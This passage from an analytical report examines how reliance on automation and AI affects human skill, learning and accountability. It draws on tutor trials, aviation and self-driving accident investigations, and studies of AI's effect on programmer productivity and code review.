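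A 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Casner and colleagues suggests that some skills fade more than others. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments quite well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If doctors are similar, a colonoscopist might still handle the tube expertly after years with AI but search the image less well.

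### Practice with help and exams without it

People who are still learning have less skill to lose, but machine help may stop them from acquiring it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. During practice, some could use GPT-4 freely, some had a version that gave only tutoring-style guidance, and some had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

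*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to AI did 48% better than those without it during practice, but 17% worse on the exam. If students without AI solved 50 of 100 practice problems and scored 50 on the exam, those with access would have solved 74 problems and scored about 42. The practice results alone would have suggested that the program was very effective for learning.

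The restricted version avoided most or all of this harm. This comparison is the most useful one in the experiment because both groups had an AI, and the main difference was how much of the work it would do for them.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of products meant for teaching have found gains of very different sizes. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where available.

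| Trial | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 48 school classes | 8 weeks per class | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | 2 years | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year |
| 19 universities | Full terms | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of the company's own tutor with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use the tutor in half their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. A separate company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used the tutor.

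A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google equates it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, which sounds more impressive because students in low- and middle-income countries typically learn little in a year. Stronger students gained more: by the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started equally far below would gain about 0.06.

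The tutor asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. The other classes had ordinary lessons, without devices or this lesson plan, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working in pairs on a well-structured task. Google describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

The Tennessee trial involved less teaching alongside the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly assigned whole grades of students to use the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo gave hints and questions, but not answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software.

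The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without any AI. One likely reason is that students hardly used the tutor, which leaves the thinking to them and can't help much unless they talk to it. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

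Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors built practice tutors, simulations and characters for students to interview, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, then compared how much the two groups' exam scores had changed from earlier years. The exams were typically on paper and supervised. An analysis by class gave a gain of 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51), slightly smaller than the gain in the analysis by student. Bastani was a co-author.

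Li and colleagues credit the improvement to letting instructors decide. That may be right, but no class in their trial used a standard chatbot, so they can't show that one would have done worse. The trial was also too small to establish which of the many designs worked.

A good AI tutor can apparently match a human tutor over a short course of study. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

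### Who does the difficult part

One explanation for these mixed results is that people learn from the effort of working something out, so help does harm when it removes that effort. Suppose a student has to add 1/2 and 1/4. A program that gives the answer, 3/4, does the work that would have taught the student something. If the program instead asks how many quarters make a half, the student still has to do that work. The student may write down the correct answer in both cases.

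Bastani and colleagues' test of two versions of the AI is the best evidence for this explanation, and other experiments are consistent with it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI at first. Those who had started with the AI solved 71% of the last three problems without it, a lower rate than people who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who could use AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

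*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) looked at effort more directly. The researchers gave people logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked more when help cost less, and those who put in more independent effort improved more. But the study randomised the cost of help, not effort, so the people who worked harder may have improved more for other reasons, such as being more interested in puzzles.

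Other studies show that free access to answers does not always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor only after reading on their own, and some had the tutor without that restriction. The tutor improved learning, and students with access to it did not read less. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI on a business problem did no worse when they then answered questions about it without AI, and some did slightly better. But the questions came immediately and concerned the same problem, so they didn't test whether people could solve a new one.

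The explanation is well supported for unrestricted help with school mathematics, but only plausible elsewhere. It doesn't predict how much people will learn from a tutor that withholds answers, since that also depends on whether they use it and what their teachers do. Most of the experiments ended within hours or weeks. The reanalysis of feedback described earlier suggests another difference, which is that a tutor can tell a student at once which answers were wrong, whereas many people who use machine advice at work never find out.

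A program that outlines polyps spares the doctor the effort of noticing them unaided. On this explanation, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors should have learned less than doctors who trained without it. After well over a year of practice, their unaided detection rate had risen slightly, but it had barely changed after adjustment for differences between patients. The outlines may have held them back. The doctors may equally have reached their usual level before the trial began, since another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found no further improvement in trainees after about 300 colonoscopies. Telling these explanations apart would require a group of trainees who learned over the same period without the program.

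## Accident investigations and the assignment of blame

Lack of practice matters most when a machine suddenly stops working and a person has to take over, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. That crash is one of four cases in which official investigators have reconstructed what the person and the machine each did. The other three are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018 and 2019), counted as one case because they had the same main cause; the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona (2018); and the Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas (2026).

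| Case | Who was sensing | Who was deciding | Who could override | What the person didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Speed probes, which iced up, and the pilots | Autopilot, then the pilots | Pilots | Why the autopilot had stopped, and that the aircraft was stalling |
| 737 MAX | One faulty sensor, and the pilots | Software and pilots, against each other | Pilots, with two switches | In the first crash, that the software existed |
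| Tempe | Car's sensors, and an operator who was looking away | Car | Operator | That the car was not going to brake |
| Katy | Car and driver | Car for steering, driver for speed | Driver | Still under investigation |

Investigators and courts have different jobs. The BEA, which investigates air accidents in France, states in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that its only aim is to improve safety. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes, and US law keeps the board's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Courts decide who must pay or go to prison, so they have to connect the deaths to a fault by a particular person or company.

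### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

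The ice affected the speed readings for about a minute at most. But the copilot who was flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The copilots had full control, but the aircraft gave them poor information. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could restart the warning. The two control sticks were also not linked, so the second copilot could not feel what the first was doing.

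The BEA lists both the blocked probes and the crew's "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes. The French courts took much longer to assign blame. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal, investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, another chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

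The court explained its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), which lists the companies' faults. Airbus had:

- not displayed a message that explained the cause of the fault in its first seconds;
- not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident;
- classed the loss of speed readings as "major" instead of "dangerous", the class that would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft;
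- been slow to warn airlines about ice in the probes at high altitude.

Air France had not adequately trained its pilots for this situation and had made too little use of reports from crews who had encountered the same problem in 2008 and 2009.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The list of faults more cautiously describes each one as contributing indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it rejects the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash.

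The weak point in the verdict against Airbus and Air France is the certainty of the causal link between their errors and the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court had accepted that the companies made some errors but found no indisputable causal link to the accident. The appeal court reasoned that a stall procedure would have enabled the crew to react correctly, and noted that experts thought the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet. Better training would very probably have improved the crew's chances, but they did not respond to nearly a minute of stall warnings, so it is hard to be certain that they would have followed a new procedure.

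Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that the verdict also contradicted the public prosecutors' submissions.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It used the reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air, and did not check it against the reading from the other.

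On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain corrected it more than 20 times. MCAS activated again five seconds after each correction. The captain then gave control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

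The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's movement as a familiar fault and use the switches within seconds. In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by simulating only the tail movement. On the Lion Air flight, a failed sensor also set off a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude alerts, so the crew had a much harder problem to diagnose than Boeing's test pilots did.

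The second crew knew more than the first because, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reminded pilots about the switches, and Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. When a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX on 10 March 2019, the crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. The investigation's data indicate that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

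This case shows why being able to override a machine may not be enough. The Lion Air pilots could have stopped MCAS but didn't know it was causing the problem. The Ethiopian pilots knew what to switch off, but doing so left them to trim the plane by hand, which was physically too hard at that speed.

Ethiopia's final report (2022) on the second crash concentrated on MCAS. The US NTSB objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

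Boeing's chief executive said in April 2019 that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures Boeing had given them. Most of the legal consequences nevertheless fell on Boeing. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken that agreement, and a judge rejected a plea deal in 2024. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 under a new settlement. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors charged, a former Boeing technical pilot.

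### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. Behind the wheel was an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The NTSB's 2019 report describes the last few seconds.

1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object or a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time it changed the classification. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings.
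2. At 1.2 seconds, the software identified a collision risk. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason.
3. At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
4. Vasquez took the steering wheel just before the impact and braked just after it.

The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when it identified the risk, and hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to below 30 km/h, ignoring the brakes' response time. Volvo's emergency braking might also have helped, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

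Uber relied on Vasquez to cover the one-second delay, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. A camera in the car recorded her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Vasquez, the operator, had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against operator inattention as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg, the pedestrian, was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk.

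In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Her lawyers denied that she had been watching a television programme, and said she had only been listening to it while checking work messages on another phone.

### Katy

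On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street, crashed into a house and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 system, was on.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, supports part of this account. Butler had engaged FSD but, according to the car's data, he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

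Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* gives more detail from the criminal complaint. Butler pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, and the car went through the junction. Seconds later, FSD signalled and began to turn. Butler pressed the accelerator again and held it to the floor for about six seconds, while the car went straight on. Investigators found no mechanical fault or stuck pedal.

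This override is a normal feature of FSD, which lets a driver use the accelerator to go faster while the car continues to steer. In Katy, the override worked and the driver appears to have used it disastrously, whereas in the other three cases people failed to override a machine in time or could not do it effectively.

The data do not show why Butler pressed the accelerator. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he remembered changing the music on the touch screen and then said he "passed out". According to Electrek, medical tests found no seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or drugs. Prosecutors also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid", which they are using as evidence that he sped up on purpose. Electrek's theory is that he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. An impatient driver might well press the accelerator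 to get through a stop sign, but that doesn't explain why he would keep pressing it while heading for a house. A wrong-pedal mistake would explain this better, although so far there is no direct evidence for it.

Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, and by mid-July he had not entered a plea (ABC News, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*, 2026). Avila's relatives are suing Butler and Tesla (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the crash. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, a final report takes 12 to 24 months, so it will probably appear between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

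### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

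Her idea is that the operator had little control but got most of the blame. These two claims are worth testing separately.

| Case | Did the person have much control? | Who has faced legal consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Yes, but with misleading information | Airbus and Air France |
| 737 MAX | Some, against software that kept restarting | Boeing |
| Tempe | Yes, if she had been watching | Operator (Uber settled with relatives) |
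| Katy | Apparently yes | Driver, with a civil case against Tesla pending |

Air France 447 is not an independent test of Elish's idea, because she developed it partly from that case. Early attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the 2026 conviction puts the legal blame on the companies. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the conviction as an essential stage in recognising who was responsible.

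The 737 MAX fits the first claim best, at least for the Lion Air crew. The second claim fits only the early reaction, when Boeing pointed to the pilots' failure to follow procedures. Investigators then obtained documents and simulator results that made this explanation hard to defend. Public blame can therefore shift away from the operator, but here that took a second crash and extensive investigation.

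The Tempe crash is the closest match on blame, because Vasquez was the only person convicted, but it fits less well on control. At about 69 km/h, hard braking would have stopped the car in roughly 26 metres, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had considerable influence over whether the car hit someone, though little over how Uber designed it or staffed the tests.

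On present evidence, the Katy crash doesn't fit this pattern. If the data are right, Butler, the driver, directly caused the speed that killed Avila, and was also the first to blame the machine. Tesla could still share some responsibility. Condon (2026) notes in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* that experts and regulators had complained that the name Full Self-Driving was misleading, and Tesla has since added "(Supervised)". But trusting a system too much would normally lead a driver to do too little, whereas Butler pressed the accelerator all the way down.

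The pilots of all three airliners died, so prosecutors could not have charged them, whereas Vasquez and Butler survived. The difference in convictions between aviation and driving in these cases may also partly reflect who was alive to stand trial.

### Agreeing to watch

One reply to Elish is that people who accept a duty to monitor a machine are responsible for doing it. Vasquez was a paid operator whose main task was to watch the road, and Uber's rules banned using a phone while driving. Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez doing that job. If operators could escape responsibility because monitoring is boring, nobody could rely on a human monitor.

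This is a good argument for holding Vasquez partly responsible. People can't always stop their attention from drifting, but they can decide not to use a phone. The argument is much weaker for the Lion Air pilots, who could not have agreed to supervise software that Boeing had not told them about. The Air France copilots had agreed to take over if the autopilot failed, but the airline was responsible for preparing them to do it.

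An operator's acceptance of the duty to pay attention also doesn't relieve the company of its own duty. Uber could predict that some operators would stop paying attention, because psychologists had warned about this since the 1950s, and it had a camera that could have detected the problem. A company that relies on people for a task they are known to do badly is responsible for checking whether they do it. The strongest complaint about Tempe is therefore that only Vasquez faced criminal charges, not that she was charged.

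Civil courts can divide responsibility more easily than criminal courts, which have to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Electrek describes a Florida case in which a jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal crash to a driver who had misused Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system, and 33% to Tesla. The NTSB also attributed the Tempe crash to several parties, although only one of them was convicted.

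### What case reports can show

Accident reports are most useful for explaining how accidents happen. Crash totals would not have revealed that Uber's software waited one second before braking, or that MCAS relied on a single sensor. Engineers can also use these details to decide what to change. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both sensors, normally acts only once for each event, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the controls.

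Accident investigations can correct a mistaken account of who was in control. After a Tesla crashed near Houston in 2021, local officials said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB examined the steering wheel and the car's data recorder, and found that the driver's seat had been occupied.

Case reports can't show how often such failures happen. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was on. The regulator chose those crashes because they looked important, and the count doesn't include the millions of trips that ended safely.

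Reports also seldom include accidents that people or machines prevented. The two aviation cases are partial exceptions. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings, and all landed safely. Crews may not have reported other cases, so these flights can't be used to calculate the chance of a crash. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault, used the switches and landed.

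Those flights make the later crews' mistakes look worse, because they show that a crew could cope with each fault, but they also show that the companies had warnings before anyone died. The Lion Air crew who landed safely did not fully record what had happened, so the next crew took off without knowing that the aircraft had already pushed its own nose down.

Once investigators understand how an accident happened, they can sometimes estimate the risk of another. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The estimate depended on assumptions about how often sensors would fail and how well pilots would respond. The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the analysis.

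## Surveys and usage records

Researchers use surveys and usage records to learn what machines do for people on ordinary days, whereas accident reports cover the rare days when something goes badly wrong. People know whether they like a machine, but they often can't tell how much it improves their work, because they don't see how the same work would have gone without it.

### What clinicians thought of AI Consult

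Korom and colleagues ended their 2025 study in Kenya with an anonymous survey. All the responding clinicians who had AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. However, the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failures.

Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the program answered the survey, and those who disliked the program may have been less likely to reply. But all 36 said it helped, so even if the other 21 thought it was useless, 63% of the whole group found it helpful. Clinicians also gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated only one in eight. Some complained about unnecessary alerts, such as a red one for prescribing an injection to a patient who was vomiting too much to keep medicine down.

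The clinicians could not easily judge the program's effect on patients. The median clinician saw about 400 patients during the study. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, as in the later trial, about eight of those 400 would have a treatment failure. Preventing a quarter of these failures would help two patients, a difference the clinician would hardly notice even if told every patient's outcome. Single successes are easier to remember. The clinical officer who found a baby's heart defect after an alert said she would otherwise have missed it (Michigan Public, 2026). She may well be right, but one case doesn't show how often the program helps.

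Patients' behaviour can be misleading too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have felt better cared for because they got a drug they didn't need.

### Programmers who felt faster

People's beliefs about speed are easier to check, because researchers can compare them with recorded times. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The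 programmers reported how long each task took and usually recorded their screens.

| | Time per task with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it took 80. They made this error even though they had reported the times themselves. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison, and waiting for a program to write code may feel easier than writing it.

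The slowdown applied to a small group of developers who knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI was useless in other settings. One participant admitted, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

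METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

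The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how current tools affect programmers' speed. The gap between the programmers' believed and measured speed is still a good reason to be careful with surveys, though METR knows of no other study that has measured both in the same programmers.

METR (2026) has since tried to ask better questions, surveying 349 technical workers in early 2026. They typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the time saved adds little value if the chart isn't important to the project.

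Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

Records of AI use can overstate how much it raises productivity. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent to estimate that they did those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the real gain. People choose which tasks to give the agent, and a large time saving on those tasks doesn't raise their overall productivity by as much.

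### What drivers say they would do

In the 2024 survey mentioned earlier, IIHS showed 1,260 owners a video of a driver steering gently across the lane. Most thought their own car would keep helping to steer, whether or not it had this feature, which IIHS calls cooperative steering.

The owners then watched motorway scenes from the driver's seat, with the assistance switched on. In one, the car passed a pickup truck towing a trailer, with its wheels touching the lane line. In another, the truck and trailer had been weaving. Owners whose cars actually allowed cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing the steady truck, and 48% less likely with the weaving one. These differences are relative, so if 50% of the other owners had said they would keep their hands off beside the steady truck, 30% of the owners with cooperative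 steering would have said the same.

The two groups gave similar answers about their hands on a clear road, which is some evidence that owners with cooperative steering were not just more careful drivers. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people are less willing to intervene if they have to keep switching the system back on. Owners' answers also matched how their cars actually worked more closely than how they thought their cars worked, as one would expect if habits come from experience. But people choose their cars, so buyers of Fords and Nissans may differ from buyers of Teslas and General Motors cars in other ways.

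The survey recorded what owners said they do, and nobody observed them driving. They were watching a video in which the truck was in plain view, and the question drew attention to their hands. On a real road, the same person might be looking at a phone and not notice the truck. A driver who does hold the wheel might still react too late, or might have avoided the crash anyway. Researchers would have to compare the crash records of similar cars with and without cooperative steering to find out whether it prevents crashes.

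### Who asks an AI about patients

Usage records show what people did without relying on their memory. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes how about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions. The number who used it each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026.

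Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives more detail about the users. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most questions per month. Among physicians, those who had graduated within the past ten years used the service most relative to their numbers, followed by those still in specialist training. This heavier use by early-career doctors makes it more important to know whether AI helps or hinders learning, but the records don't show whether they think a case through before they ask.

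Just over half of the questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language medical site, points out that most published evaluations of medical AI cover diagnosis and exam questions. Little is therefore known about how reliable such services are at choosing a treatment or a dose, a much more common use than diagnosis.

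Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of illness. It makes sense to look up what one doesn't know, but a heart specialist who asks about a skin disease is less able to recognise a wrong answer. The experiments on fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds suggest that people get more from a machine on tasks they can already do well, so OpenEvidence may be both most useful and most risky for questions outside a clinician's field.

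About 90% of users came back from one month to the next. They presumably found the service useful, as did the Kenyan clinicians and the programmers in METR's first study, but that doesn't show that it improved their work. The Harvard study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

### More code than people can check

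Records from software companies also show what people produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the share they later undid did not rise. AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had raised output by 46%. Developers did not seem to be splitting their work up to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

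The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The figures below are rough estimates for every 100 pull requests at the start, based on the shares that He and colleagues report.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
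| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, so AI was often checking AI's work, and the two may have made the same mistakes.

The steady share of reverted changes is only modestly reassuring. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Hidden security flaws, or code that will be hard to modify later, wouldn't show up in this measure. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage.

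In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether extra code became finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools.

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
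|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers say they can now do a day's work in minutes. They may be writing code that much faster without finishing much more software.

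Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day and has time to review 12. With AI, it writes 28. If people must review every change, the team can finish only 12 a day, 20% more than before, and 16 unreviewed changes pile up daily. The team can hire reviewers, review less carefully or let a program do the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied did all three to some extent.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula in which the code from one stage and the human effort at the next combine to produce output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, of 0.25. That is low. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights,

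output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Code and effort both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With effort still at 1, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, whereas doubling both code and effort would double it.

The researchers inferred this bottleneck from the shrinking gains without observing people at work, so review may not be the only cause. Someone also has to decide what to build and when it is ready. A count of releases could also understate the benefit if each release now contains more improvements. But app store data show little sign of a larger benefit to users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

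*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that reviewers' use of AI removes the difficulty of having too much to review. Only 1% of the developers had never used AI for reviewing, and 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI because they already have too much to review. 89% check whether the AI's comments are valid, which takes up some of the time it saves.
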